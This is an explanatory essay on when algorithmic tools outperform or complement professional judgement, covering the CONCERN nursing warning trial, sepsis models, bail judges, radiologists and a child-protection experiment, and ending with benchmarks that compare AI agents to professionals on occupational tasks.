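In 2025 *Nature Medicine* published a year-long randomised trial of CONCERN at four hospitals in New York and Massachusetts. The researchers planned to include 86 units, a mix of ordinary wards and intensive care, and randomly chose which would get the coloured dots. The trial covered 60,893 hospital stays, according to Liu's summary for the website JournalFeed.

At any given moment, a patient on a unit with CONCERN was 35.6 per cent less likely to die than a patient on a unit without it. The results were compatible with a reduction of between 22 and 47 per cent. When the researchers planned the trial, they expected about 37.5 deaths for every 10,000 days that patients spent in hospital. At that rate, CONCERN would prevent about 13 of those deaths.

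Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives* also reports a 7.5 per cent lower risk of sepsis and about 25 per cent more transfers to intensive care. More transfers can be a good result if patients arrive while treatment can still help them, as Yin, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *Clinical Surveillance Technologies in Nonintensive Care Unit Hospital Settings*, a review of 28 trials of warning and monitoring systems.

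The researchers first reported that the system cut length of stay by 11.2 per cent, a figure the project's website still gives. Yin and colleagues cite a 2026 correction that puts the reduction at about 4 per cent, or roughly six hours of a six-day stay. They still describe the risk of death as lower.

A one-third fall in deaths is a large effect for a warning shown as a coloured dot. No type of system clearly saved lives in the review's main analysis of deaths, which pooled six trials of other systems. But those trials had fewer than 14,000 observations in total, so they can't rule out a large benefit.

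Besides the dots, the CONCERN units had posters, pocket cards, about half an hour of staff training and a colleague who promoted the system, all of which the other units lacked. Reminders to watch for early signs of deterioration might help patients even if the dots were random. All four hospitals also belong to the two health systems where the researchers developed CONCERN, and hospitals with less interest in it might use it less carefully.

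In a follow-up analysis of 1,013 hospital stays with an unplanned transfer to intensive care, fewer patients from CONCERN units died. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the death rate among transferred patients would fall without any lives being saved if the dots led doctors to transfer more patients who were only slightly ill. The trial's main result avoids this problem because it includes all patients on the units.

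CONCERN has since spread to more hospitals. A study of its use in five American health systems is due to run until January 2027, but it is observational, so it cannot test the system the way the trial did. At a rural hospital, the system's scores agreed with experts' reading of the charts 97 per cent of the time across 265 patients, though high agreement is easy to reach if most of the patients were stable.

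### Two ways of using a clinician's suspicion

The first version of the Epic Sepsis Model also picked up clinicians' suspicions, apparently by accident, because it used antibiotics as an input. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) lists this input among the likely reasons for the model's poor performance.

A nurse's extra checks are as much a sign of suspicion as a doctor's order for antibiotics, but the doctor may not know about them. Rossetti and colleagues note that other staff rarely look at nurses' comments in the electronic record. The nurse usually cannot order a transfer to intensive care, so she has to convince someone who can. CONCERN can therefore be useful even though the nurse already knows what it will show. Its developers understood how nurses detect trouble and where their knowledge fails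 to reach other staff.

The Epic model's alerts were also a burden. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* cites research on admitted patients in which the first version detected 33 per cent of sepsis cases and only 12 per cent of its alerts were correct, or about seven false alarms for each correct alert. According to *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, the University of Michigan paused the alerts in April 2020, early in the Covid-19 pandemic, after nurses complained that there were too many. The pandemic had changed the mix of patients, which may have made the model less accurate, though even accurate alerts can be disruptive when a hospital is short of staff.

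In 2022, Epic released a second version that each hospital can adjust to its own past records. By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using it, although more than 100 healthcare organisations still had the original. Wong and colleagues tested both versions on 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems. The AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92 for the new version and from 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one.

The new version also did more than repeat what doctors already suspected. When it correctly flagged a patient, it typically did so 1.4 to 7.1 hours before clinicians first ordered antibiotics or a relevant test. However, the study counted a case as sepsis only if clinicians had ordered a culture and given antibiotics. This standard, like the radiology labels that came from radiologists, leaves out anything the experts missed. The study also excluded the 10 to 30 per cent of sepsis cases, depending on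 the health system, that appeared in the first hour, before a blood count was available.

False alarms remain common. With the threshold set to catch 60 per cent of cases, only 13 to 26 per cent of the flagged patients had sepsis. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* found about 24 false alerts for each correct one when it counted every prediction separately. The model makes a new prediction every 15 minutes, so a patient wrongly flagged for 12 hours counts as 48 errors by this method, but as one error when counting by patient. Hospitals can silence repeat alerts, but someone still has to check the first one.

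CONCERN's developers tried to avoid this problem. Clinicians told them they did not want alarms that interrupted their work, so the dots only change colour. The developers also limited the share of patients whose dots could be yellow or red at any time. These choices came from asking clinicians how they deal with warnings, which is separate from how nurses recognise decline. A developer could make the same choices for a model that used only vital signs.

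Nobody can yet say how much each kind of understanding contributed. The studies of the Epic model measured how well it predicted sepsis, while the CONCERN trial measured whether patients survived. The response to a warning also seems to matter. *Artificial intelligence (AI)-triggered rapid response notifications were associated with lower mortality* (Xi, 2026) describes an AI system that automatically called the rapid response team. The system was associated with lower hospital mortality, but other changes may have contributed.

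A trial with three groups of units could separate the causes. The first group would have training and dots based on nurses' charting, the second would have the same training and dots but with scores based on vital signs, and the third would have neither training nor dots. Equally few deaths in the first two groups would suggest that the display and training were the main cause, while fewer deaths in the first group than in the second would point to the nurses' charting.

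### If the charting changes

CONCERN depends on nurses charting more when they are worried, and its success could weaken this link. The display lists the reasons for each score, so nurses can learn what raises it. Allegheny County withheld such details from its call screeners because it feared they would adjust their entries. A nurse who makes a few extra entries to get a doctor's attention is at least still worried about the patient. It would be worse if managers began to judge nurses by how often they chart, because nurses would then chart more for everyone and the patients in danger would no longer stand out.

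The monitoring that a score prompts can also affect the score. Suppose a patient's dot turns yellow and the doctor asks the nurse to check him every hour. The extra entries could keep the dot yellow after he has begun to recover. Because the developers limited the number of yellow dots, he might even take one from a patient who needs it.

Charting also varies for reasons unrelated to the patient. A new nurse may check often because she is nervous. On a short-staffed night, when patients are most at risk, an experienced nurse may have no time to chart until the end of her shift. The 12-hour window lets the model use late entries, but by then the doctor may have seen a green dot and gone to another patient. Rossetti and colleagues acknowledged that staff might overlook patients with green dots, and during training they told staff not to rely on the colour alone.

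Automation could change the pattern more abruptly. When a monitor sends vital signs straight to the record, the number of entries no longer shows that a nurse chose to check. In *The Effect of Continuous Versus Periodic Vital Sign Monitoring on Disease Severity*, nurses confirmed extra sets of vital signs more often after a hospital introduced continuous monitoring, but patients who went to intensive care were no sicker than before. A model trained on the old records could have wrongly counted the additional entries as signs of greater concern among nurses. Rossetti and colleagues expect nurses to add more comments as monitors take over the measurements, and plan to adapt the model.

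But software is beginning to write the words as well. *AI Comes for Nursing* (Wells and Park, 2026) describes a fictional nurse, based on the experiences of real ones, who spends part of her shift correcting AI summaries of patients' charts. If software drafts a note for every patient, a note no longer shows that the nurse thought something was worth writing down. The note may also mention chest pain because the patient did, whether or not the nurse was concerned.

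Nurses have good reason to want less charting. One of the project's studies found that they entered about one item a minute. Rossetti chairs a campaign to reduce the documentation burden, according to AMIA, a professional association for health informatics. Reducing charting is compatible with the warning system if hospitals cut the entries they require and keep the ones nurses choose to make. Fewer routine entries might make the optional ones easier to notice. Nurses would know which entries are which, and Brad Goettl, chief nursing officer of the American Nurses Enterprise, wants bedside nurses to help decide how hospitals use AI (Hagland, 2026).

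After any change in charting, a hospital that uses CONCERN should at least check whether the dots still predict which patients deteriorate. It could temporarily hide the dots from staff so that their reactions don't affect the result, although that is hard to justify if the dots save lives. Adding vital signs to the model would make it less dependent on nurses' habits.

Another option is to ask nurses directly. For a Dutch warning score, nurses record signs of their worry. CONCERN's developers decided against this because it meant more charting. But if a hospital automates most of its charting, nurses could have time to answer one extra question themselves.

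## When doubts about workers' judgement are justified

CONCERN depends on nurses' worry being well founded, and the records suggest that it usually is. In tests of many other kinds of professional judgement, simple formulas have often done better than the professionals.

In 1954, the psychologist Paul Meehl published the best-known comparison of human and statistical forecasts, a review of about 20 studies. Most of the forecasters were clinical psychologists predicting outcomes such as academic success and violence. The formulas used only some of the information the clinicians had, yet they were more accurate in almost every case, as the psychologists Kahneman and Klein recount in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009).

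Grove and Meehl (1996), in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, described two ways of making a prediction from a file of facts about a person. In clinical prediction, someone reads the file, thinks about it, perhaps talks to colleagues and reaches a view. In mechanical prediction, an equation or other fixed procedure turns the facts into a forecast. The file can include an interviewer's ratings, so even the mechanical method may need a skilled person to collect the facts. The dispute is about whether a person or a fixed procedure should combine them.

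Later reviews supported Meehl. Grove, Zald and colleagues, in *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (2000), combined studies of human health and behaviour and found mechanical predictions about 10 per cent more accurate on average. The mechanical method was substantially better in 33 to 47 per cent of the studies, depending on the analysis. According to a later summary quoted in *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, at most 5 per cent of the 136 studies favoured the clinician. In roughly half of them, neither method had a large advantage. When the two are similarly accurate, the formula is still the better choice if it costs less than a clinician's time, but a clinic that adopted it would often see no dramatic improvement in accuracy.

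Meehl thought clinicians did badly partly because they neglected base rates, meaning how common an outcome is overall. Suppose that 5 patients in 100 will become violent, and that a warning sign appears in 4 of those 5 and in 19 of the other 95. A clinician who knows that most violent patients have the sign may feel fairly sure that a patient with the sign will become violent. But only 4 of the 23 patients with the sign, about 17 per cent, will become violent.

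People also often reach different conclusions when they see the same file twice. In a 1970 study, Goldberg asked 29 clinicians to judge whether patients were psychotic or neurotic, using 11 personality test scores for each patient. From each clinician's answers, he worked out how much weight that clinician put on each score, and he applied the resulting formula to new patients. The formula, which only applied the clinician's own weights in the same way every time, was almost always more accurate than the clinician.

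Clinicians can't detect these errors by asking themselves how sure they are. As a psychologist in the Israeli army, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training and felt sure he knew how each would turn out. Feedback from the training school showed that his assessments were nearly worthless, but he felt just as certain about the next candidate. He called this the "illusion of validity". The illusion is one reason interviews like those with Allegheny County's call screeners can't show whether overrides are sound.

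Meehl's comparison of experts with statistical formulas starts after someone has chosen what to predict, so it can't justify choosing a poor proxy. But when the outcome is well chosen and the expert and the formula use the same information, an organisation needs a good reason to prefer the expert's forecast.

### When intuition deserves trust

Klein, by contrast, had studied commanders of firefighting crews, who usually considered only one plan. They imagined carrying it out, changed it if they foresaw a problem, and moved on to another plan only if they could not fix the first. They had learned to recognise what kind of situation they were in through more than a decade of real and simulated fires.

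Kahneman and Klein expected to disagree about intuition but mostly agreed. They concluded that its quality depends on whether the environment is regular enough for the available cues to predict what will happen, and whether the person has had a chance to learn those regularities through practice and good feedback. Larrick and Feiler's *Expertise in Decision Making* describes a clear consensus since the 1990s that decision-making expertise exists but develops only under certain conditions.

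Nurses in newborn intensive care meet both conditions when they look for infections. An infection tends to change a baby's colour, breathing and behaviour in similar ways from one baby to the next. A nurse watches the same babies for hours, and a blood test soon shows whether she was right.

Researchers found that neonatal nurses could detect life-threatening infections in infants before blood tests came back positive. At first the nurses could not explain how they did it. When interviewed about particular incidents, they described a range of cues. Some were missing from the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs in adults. A developer who checked the nurses' answers against a textbook on adult infections might have replaced correct answers with wrong ones. Nurses at a second hospital confirmed the cues, and the researchers turned them into a training programme.

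Judges who decide whether to release defendants before trial are in a much worse position to learn. If a released defendant commits another offence, it may be months later, and a different judge will probably hear the new case. If a judge detains a defendant, she never finds out whether he would have come back to court. The cues are also weak, since most released defendants do nothing wrong. A judge can therefore become more confident over thousands of cases without becoming more accurate.

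*Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) cites research showing that a simple decision tree with a few cues could accurately reproduce British bail decisions. Relying on a few cues is not necessarily a fault, since Meehl's formulas also used only a few. But a judge who gets so little feedback has no good way to discover that she chose the wrong cues.

The conditions apply separately to each kind of judgement. A nurse who is excellent at spotting infections may be poor at predicting which babies will struggle at school, because she never learns how they do there.

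### Bail judges and the outcomes nobody sees

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, tested the judgement of 62 bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic US city. The judges decided 37,855 cases between October 2016 and March 2020. The law allowed them to consider only the risk of misconduct, meaning that the defendant would miss a court date or be arrested again before the case ended.

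For each defendant, the judges received a report with two risk scores from 1 to 6 and a recommendation. The algorithm recommended detention for the 16 per cent of defendants with the highest score for new offences. Judges overrode 12 per cent of its recommendations to release and 54 per cent of its recommendations to detain.

Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate, because counting failures would be unfair to lenient judges, who release more risky people. For a judge who released 80 per cent of defendants, the researchers asked what would have happened if the court had released the 80 per cent with the lowest risk scores.

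The court's records don't directly show whether an algorithm would make better release decisions than a judge. Suppose a judge releases 80 of 100 defendants and 12 of them misbehave, a rate of 15 per cent. The algorithm would also have released 80 people, 70 of them the same ones. Of those 70, 9 misbehaved. The judge jailed the other 10, so nobody knows what they would have done if released. If all 10 would have behaved, the algorithm's rate is 9 out of 80, or about 11 per cent. If all 10 would have misbehaved, it is 19 out of 80, or about 24 per cent. The judge may therefore have done better or worse than the algorithm.

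This is the selection problem: a decision determines whose outcomes anyone gets to see. In the real data, assuming the best and then the worst about the detained defendants gave a share of judges who did worse than the algorithm of anywhere from 0 to 98 per cent. Angelova and colleagues narrowed this range by using differences between judges:

1. Defendants came before whichever judge was on duty. Among people arrested at the same time and place, this was close to random, so lenient and strict judges saw similar defendants.
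2. Some judges released nearly everyone. The misconduct rate among the people they released is close to the rate for all defendants.
3. The researchers plotted each judge's misconduct rate against the share of defendants that judge released, fitted a line and extended it to a release rate of 100 per cent. They estimated that 14.7 per cent of all defendants would misbehave if released.
4. They repeated this for defendants below each risk score. For the group of just over 80 per cent whom the algorithm would release, the estimate was 13.8 per cent.

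They found that 90 per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm. On average, the judges' decisions raised the misconduct rate by 2.4 percentage points. An estimated 69 per cent did worse than if they had chosen at random whom to release, although the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 40 per cent to nearly 100.

The averages make this easier to believe. Judges released 83 per cent of defendants, and 15.9 per cent of those misbehaved, compared with an estimated 14.7 per cent for all defendants. These figures imply a misconduct rate of about 9 per cent for the detained ((14.7 − 0.83 × 15.9) ÷ 0.17 ≈ 8.8), which would make them safer than the people released. This rate is rough, because a small error in the 14.7 changes it a lot, and the detained could have been somewhat riskier than the rest. But there is little sign that the judges were picking out the dangerous defendants.

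The result depends on the line continuing straight to 100 per cent. When the researchers extended it only as far as the most lenient judge, and beyond that point made the assumption most favourable to the judges, at least 87 per cent still did worse. Judges might also have cared more about violent crime than about missed court dates. When the researchers weighted each kind of misconduct by its cost to society, 91 per cent did worse.

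However, the judges had little information. They usually decided from the written report before the hearing, which lasted less than five minutes. The study is strong evidence against letting judges correct an algorithm after reading a report, but weaker evidence about judges who question the defendant.

### What marked the better judges

The other 10 per cent of judges beat the algorithm. This was unlikely to be luck, because judges who did well in the first half of their cases tended to do well in the second half too. The data were too noisy to rate each judge reliably, so the researchers compared the judges who were very likely worse than the algorithm with all the others.

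The better group had no more experience than the others and overrode the algorithm about as often. Former police officers were less likely to be in it, but that was the only clear difference among the eight characteristics the researchers examined, so it could be a coincidence.

Both groups also used the facts that went into the algorithm in nearly the same way, but they differed in how they used the rest of the report. The weaker judges were harsher on defendants who had no telephone number or lived in another state, although these facts were weak predictors of risk. They were more lenient towards people charged with violence against an adult, which was a stronger predictor. They also set cash bail more often, while the better judges more often required treatment for drug or alcohol problems.

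The weaker judges also overreacted to dramatic events. After they heard the case of a person arrested for a serious violent crime while on release, their release rate for unrelated defendants fell by 5.6 percentage points over the next four shifts. The better judges' rate hardly changed after such cases.

So extra information helped some judges and misled others. An employer who treated them all according to the average result would lose what the better judges add. But giving them all unlimited discretion because the best use it well would allow many harmful overrides. Years of service would not help the employer tell the better judges from the rest.

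Other research also gives reason to doubt people's judgement. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) reviews experiments in which people usually chose badly when they departed from an algorithm's advice. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in judicial decisions, describes a 2019 experiment by Green and Chen in which an algorithm's advice made people's predictions more accurate, but still less accurate than the algorithm's own.

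Overrides also depend on what a judge stands to lose. Albright's *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* used a natural experiment on bail and found that a recommendation of leniency increased lenient decisions by 30 to 40 per cent in borderline cases. Her results fit the idea that a recommendation changes the consequences of a decision for the judge, perhaps because a judge who followed it can share the blame. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) found that judges followed recommendations to detain much more often just before they faced re-election. Misconduct changed little, but a court that measured only how often judges agreed with the algorithm would have seen an improvement.

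### Radiologists who saw an AI's predictions

Radiologists get more feedback than bail judges, and they normally have information about the patient that an image-reading program lacks. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) tested whether radiologists could combine that information with an AI program's predictions. The researchers had 227 radiologists read chest X-rays of patients from Stanford's hospitals. Sometimes the radiologists saw only the image. At other times they also saw the program's predictions, the patient's clinical history or both.

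The researchers faced their own selection problem, because hospitals do follow-up tests mainly on patients whose radiologist suspected something. They therefore asked five chest specialists to assess every patient and used the average of their opinions as the correct answer, though specialists can agree and still be wrong.

The AI agreed with the specialists more closely than 78 per cent of the radiologists did. Showing the radiologists its predictions did not improve their estimates on average, even though the estimates moved towards the AI's. Showing them the clinical history reduced their deviation from the specialists' answer by 4 per cent. Confident predictions that a patient did not have the condition improved the radiologists' estimates, while uncertain predictions made them worse.

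In principle, extra information should never make a careful reasoner worse on average. Agarwal and colleagues explain the result with a model of how people update their beliefs. It uses odds, the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it is false:

final odds = (strength of the AI's evidence)ᵇ × (own odds)ᵈ

In a correct calculation, *b* and *d* are both 1, and the "strength" includes only what the AI adds to what the radiologist has already noticed. The radiologists gave the AI's evidence too little weight compared with their own, so *b* was smaller than *d*. They also treated the AI's evidence as independent of theirs, although both came from the same X-ray.

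Suppose a radiologist sees a faint shadow and puts the chance of disease at 20 per cent, which is odds of 0.25. The AI's prediction, taken by itself, is four times as common in patients with the disease as in patients without it. But the prediction is mostly based on the same shadow, so it should multiply the radiologist's odds by only 1.5. The correct odds are 1.5 × 0.25 = 0.375, or a 27 per cent chance.

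If she treats the AI as a separate witness, she gets odds of 4 × 0.25 = 1, or 50 per cent. If she also gives it only half its weight (*b* = 0.5), she multiplies by the square root of 4 and gets odds of 0.5, or 33 per cent. Her estimate is still too high, even though she has underweighted the AI. If she orders more tests whenever the chance is above 30 per cent, using the AI has led her to order tests that the correct calculation would not support.

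Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, unless training can correct these errors, hospitals should give most cases either to the AI alone or to a radiologist who does not see its prediction. The radiologists' knowledge had value, because combining it perfectly with the AI's predictions would have matched the specialists better than the AI alone did. But the radiologists combined the two badly, and Meehl's clinicians also did worse than the formulas at combining information.

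The experiment used old cases and an AI model first published in 2019. A newer model would presumably be more accurate, but the radiologists would still look at the same image as the AI and could count that image's evidence twice.

### The child-protection trial

On average, the radiologists and the AI did not achieve complementarity, in which the two together perform better than either alone. The best evidence from child protection is the field experiment in *Better Together?* by Marie-Pascale Grimon and Christopher Mills (revised February 2026).

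The trial took place in a large Colorado county from November 2020 to March 2022. Teams of about five social workers met each weekday morning to decide which reported families to investigate. A tool that predicted foster care, like Allegheny County's, gave a score from 1 to 20. Grimon and Mills randomly assigned 4,681 children, by household, to a group whose scores the teams could see or a group whose scores were hidden. Using the score was voluntary, and the teams recorded it in at least 73 per cent of the decisions where it was available.

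The main outcomes came from statewide hospital records, which cover children whether or not the county investigated them. The researchers therefore largely avoided the selection problem, and they didn't have to treat the agency's own decisions as proof of harm.

Hospital admissions with an injury fell by 21 per cent, from about 17 to 13 for every 100 children. If the tool had no effect, a difference at least this large would arise by chance about 7 per cent of the time, slightly above the usual 5 per cent limit. An index of six kinds of hospital visit linked to maltreatment also fell, and that result was just within the limit (4.6 per cent). The researchers had chosen the six measures in advance, but not this way of combining them. All six fell, so the tool probably helped, though the size of the benefit is uncertain.

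The teams investigated about 30 per cent of reports whether or not they could see the score, and they did not investigate high-scoring children more often when they could see it, so they were not simply following it. But they seem to have chosen better with the tool. Investigators found injuries on about 11 per cent of the children they visited when the team had the tool, compared with 6 per cent when it did not. The children whom teams decided not to investigate also tended to have fewer worrying hospital visits afterwards when the team had the tool.

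The teams' notes suggest an explanation. With the score available, they more often mentioned brothers and sisters, custody, and whether a problem was new or old. The score summarised the family's history but did not use the latest allegation, which the team had just heard. Grimon and Mills think the score made it easier for the workers to piece together the past and let them concentrate on what had changed. The benefits appeared almost entirely in complicated cases, such as those where the notes expressed uncertainty. Seeing any score may also have reminded the teams to consider the family's history.

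This may be why the tool helped these workers while the radiologists gained nothing on average. The Colorado teams knew what the score contained and had important information that it lacked. They also had to reach a unanimous decision, so colleagues could object if a worker misread the score.

The trial gives direct evidence that workers did better with the tool than without it. The claim that they also did better than the tool would have done alone rests on estimates, because the law did not allow a group in which the score made the decisions. Grimon and Mills imagined a rule that investigated the 30 per cent of children with the highest scores. They then used the group without the tool to estimate what would have happened:

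- Where the workers and the rule agreed, the records showed the outcome.
- Where the workers had investigated but the rule would not have, the researchers assumed that the child would have been no worse off without the visit. This favours the rule.
- Where the rule would have investigated but the workers had not, the researchers tried a range of guesses about how much a visit would have helped.

Under realistic guesses, children did better when workers had the tool than they would have under the rule. But the difference was within the margin of error, so the trial does not establish that the workers beat the tool.

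A second estimate was for a milder policy that would require the county to investigate every child with a very high score. Without the tool, teams had passed over some children who scored 20 and later had many hospital visits. With it, the children they passed over at that score were much closer to average, so forcing teams to investigate them would have achieved little.

The narrower racial gap in investigations of low-risk children needs the most caution, because only 170 of the children were Black and some of the groups compared had as few as 23 children. Across all Black children, the investigation rate fell by about 13 percentage points, but this estimate was imprecise. The apparent narrowing of gaps in children's health could also be due to chance. The estimates suggest that following the score alone would have sent investigators to more Hispanic and low-income families. This is a reason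 to keep workers involved, but it is again a calculation about a policy that nobody tried.

### Risk and benefit

A team can choose better without investigating more high-scoring families if the riskiest families are not the ones a visit helps most. Suppose a county has time for one more visit and must choose between two families, each with one child.

| | Chance of harm without a visit | Chance of harm with a visit | Reduction |
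|---|---:|---:|---:|
| First family | 60% | 55% | 5 points |
| Second family | 30% | 10% | 20 points |

An investigator who ranks families by risk would visit the first family. Over 100 such pairs, 55 children in the first families and 30 in the second would come to harm, 85 in all. If the investigator visited the second family each time, 60 children in the first families and 10 in the second would come to harm, 70 in all. Following the risk ranking would therefore result in 15 more children being harmed, even though every prediction is accurate.

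The first family may have had several visits already, so one more would change little. Of the children with the highest score in the Colorado trial, the county had investigated 30 per cent within the previous year. In the second family, the danger may come from a new partner whom the mother would ask to leave once someone explained the risk. A worker who has just heard the allegation might know this.

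Grimon and Mills suggest that the workers took the likely benefit of a visit into account. The results fit this explanation but don't prove it, and workers could be as overconfident in judging benefits as Meehl's clinicians were in judging risks.

The difference matters much less for bail. A defendant in jail can't miss his court date, so detention removes nearly all the risk of misconduct, and detaining the riskiest defendant prevents the most. Risk is therefore a reasonable standard for evaluating judges' decisions, at least if one ignores the harm that jail does to the defendant. The same standard would be unfair to a child-protection worker. If she chose the second family, her choice would count as an error in a test of her predictions, because the first child was more likely to come to harm.

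### A fair test of judgement

A fair test has to measure how the worker's choices affect people, using an outcome that matters to those people. Agreement with the tool can't replace that measure, and neither can forecast accuracy when the worker's job is to decide whom to help. The worker should also have the information she normally has. A test that withheld the caller's allegation from the Colorado teams would have removed the main information they had that the score didn't include.

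Cases where the worker and the tool disagree provide most of the evidence, because elsewhere they lead to the same action. Suppose that on many mornings the Colorado county had one visit left, and the team and the score favoured different families. The county could flip a coin to decide whose choice to follow. Researchers would then count injuries in both families, including the one that got no visit. If 200 pairs like the two families in the table were split evenly, about 70 children would come to harm in the 100 pairs where the county followed the team, and about 85 in the 100 where it followed the score.

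The coin deals with the selection problem, because chance decides which family goes without a visit. Counting harm in both families measures the benefit of the visit rather than the risk alone. Both sides also get the same number of visits, so neither can look better just by investigating more.

The county could not toss a coin when the law required a visit or the team thought a child was in immediate danger, so the test would not cover some of the most important decisions. It would also need many more than 200 pairs, because a difference of 15 between groups that small could easily be due to chance. Rating individual workers would be harder still. Nearly 38,000 bail cases were too few to rate 62 judges reliably, so a supervisor is unlikely to be able to tell from a screener's record alone whether that screener's overrides are sound.

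## Language-model agents and jobs described as lists of tasks

Testing a bail judge fairly takes thousands of decisions and several years of court records. AI companies have a quicker way to compare their products with skilled workers. They split an occupation into tasks, pay experienced people to write examples, and count how often an AI agent's work is as good as a professional's. (An agent is a language model that can carry out many steps on its own, such as opening files, running programs and searching the web.)

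The people who build these tests rely on domain experts far more than most earlier developers did. But the tests can cover only the parts of a job that an expert can write down and hand to someone else.

### How an occupation becomes a test

The usual starting point is O*NET, the government database that also supplied the tasks for the surveys of developers and workers. It describes each job as a list of short task statements and rates how relevant, frequent and important each task is. For example, one task for a computer security specialist is to find weaknesses in a system by trying to break into it.

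Researchers at OpenAI used these lists to build GDPval, a test of AI models on work done at a computer. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025), in *GDPval*, describe how they did it:

1. They picked the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5 per cent of American GDP, and looked in each for the occupations that earn the most in total and are mostly digital. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, decided which tasks were digital. An occupation qualified if digital tasks made up at least 60 per cent of its weighted list. This gave 44 occupations.
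2. They recruited professionals with an average of 14 years' experience, and turned down more than nine in ten applicants.
3. Each professional wrote a request based on real work, attached any necessary files and supplied a finished piece of work. Reviewers checked each of the 1,320 tasks about five times.
4. AI models attempted 220 of the tasks.
5. Other professionals compared the results with the human versions, without labels to show which was which. Each comparison took more than an hour on average.

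A model's score is the share of comparisons in which its work was as good as the professional's or better.

GDPval's experts chose the problems, which experts seldom did in the papers that Díaz and Smith reviewed. But the way occupations were selected still leaves out part of the work. A job with ten equally weighted tasks, six of them digital, qualifies, but the test doesn't cover the other four.

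Tests of this sort cover a small part of the economy. Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy* matches 29 public tests to the government's task lists and finds that they cover 924 of 18,797 tasks, or about 5 per cent. They reach 29 of 36 computing and mathematical occupations, but only 12 of 89 healthcare practitioner occupations. The map leaves out private tests and those that models have already mastered. Mercor recruits experts to write such tests, so it has a commercial reason to point out gaps.

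Researchers also use the lists to estimate how much of all work machines could do. Anthropic's *What work can robots do?* (2026) estimates that about 80 per cent of tasks, weighted by working time, are "exposed" to language models or robots. Most of the remaining tasks are highly interpersonal or need physical skills that robots lack. Robots can compete with people on cost for only 0.3 per cent of tasks, so exposure does not imply replacement.

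Adding up tasks in this way also assumes that they are separate. A lawyer who drafts a contract learns which clauses her client cares about and uses that knowledge when she negotiates. If an agent drafts the contract, that task is done, but she may enter the negotiation knowing less. Hinton's forecast about radiologists went wrong partly because he treated one task as the whole job.

### What the brief settles in advance

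One of OpenAI's published GDPval tasks is for a manufacturing engineer at a factory that makes cable-spooling trucks for underground mines. At the end of the production line, workers test each truck by winding a large spool of cable onto it and off again. According to the brief, this takes two people, one of whom has to turn the spool. The task is to design a jig, a device to hold and turn the spool, so that one person can do the test. The engineer has to model the jig in 3D software and present the design in a document.

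This is difficult work, but somebody has already done much of the engineer's job by noticing that the test was a problem, finding out why it needed two people and deciding that a jig was the answer. At a real factory, an engineer might hear only that trucks were leaving the line late. She would have to watch the test and talk to the people who run it. If the second worker also checks the cable for damage as it goes past, replacing that worker with a jig would let damaged cable through.

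The grading is also simpler than it would be at work. Other engineers compare two designs on a screen, but nobody builds the jig or tests it on a truck.

OpenAI's researchers acknowledge these limits. They left out tasks that involve extensive tacit knowledge, proprietary software or communication with other people. They also tested shorter briefs, cut to an average of 42 per cent of their original length by removing details such as where to find figures in the files and how to approach the problem. GPT-5 did worse on these and struggled to work out the context.

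The experiment did not give professionals the short briefs, so it doesn't show that people would have coped better. A fairer comparison would give an agent and an engineer the same vague complaint and let both question the same colleagues. Detailed briefs may also be realistic. Professionals who graded the tasks rated 89 per cent of them as well specified, meaning about as clear as they would expect at work, and a junior employee often gets a task after someone senior has worked out what needs doing.

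### The scores in 2026

Claude Opus 4.1 was the best model in the original GDPval study, with work as good as or better than the professional's in 47.6 per cent of comparisons. In March 2026, OpenAI reported 83 per cent for GPT-5.4. EconoTimes reported in October 2026 that OpenAI gave no GDPval result for its later GPT-6 Astra.

Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* tests agents on projects that freelancers had already sold, including architecture, animation and data analysis. The agent gets the client's brief and files, and human judges decide whether a reasonable client would accept its work as at least equal to the freelancer's. Half of the 240 projects had taken the freelancer more than 11.5 hours. The collection excludes work that requires direct contact with clients, so the agent never has to ask what a client meant or persuade one to drop a bad idea.

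When the index appeared, the best agent succeeded on 2.5 per cent of projects, or six out of 240. By July 2026, Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8 per cent. According to *The Looming Labor Cliff* (Hinchcliffe, 2026), Anthropic reported 41.3 per cent for Claude Fable 5.2 in November, about twice the scores of Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. The first result was a poor guide to how much freelance work agents could do a year later.

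Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, tested models on its staff's work, such as graphic design and planning research. These tasks require a model to gather its own context. When a researcher there tried to automate his job in February 2026, AI failed every task. By October the two leading models averaged 65 per cent, as Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch*.

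| Test | Context | What the score counts | Recent score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | In the brief and files | Comparisons in which the AI's work is as good or better | 83% (GPT-5.4) |
| Remote Labor Index | In the brief and files | Projects a client would accept | 41.3% (Claude Fable 5.2) |
| Epoch's staff tasks | The model has to gather it | Share of a marking scheme met | 65% (Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra) |

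These percentages measure different things. Suppose a model's research plan meets 13 of the 20 items in a marking scheme, a score of 65 per cent. An editor can fix the plan in minutes if the other seven items concern layout, but the plan is useless if one of them requires that the experiment be able to answer the question. In November, Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models, including the two in the title, met Epoch's standard for an employee.

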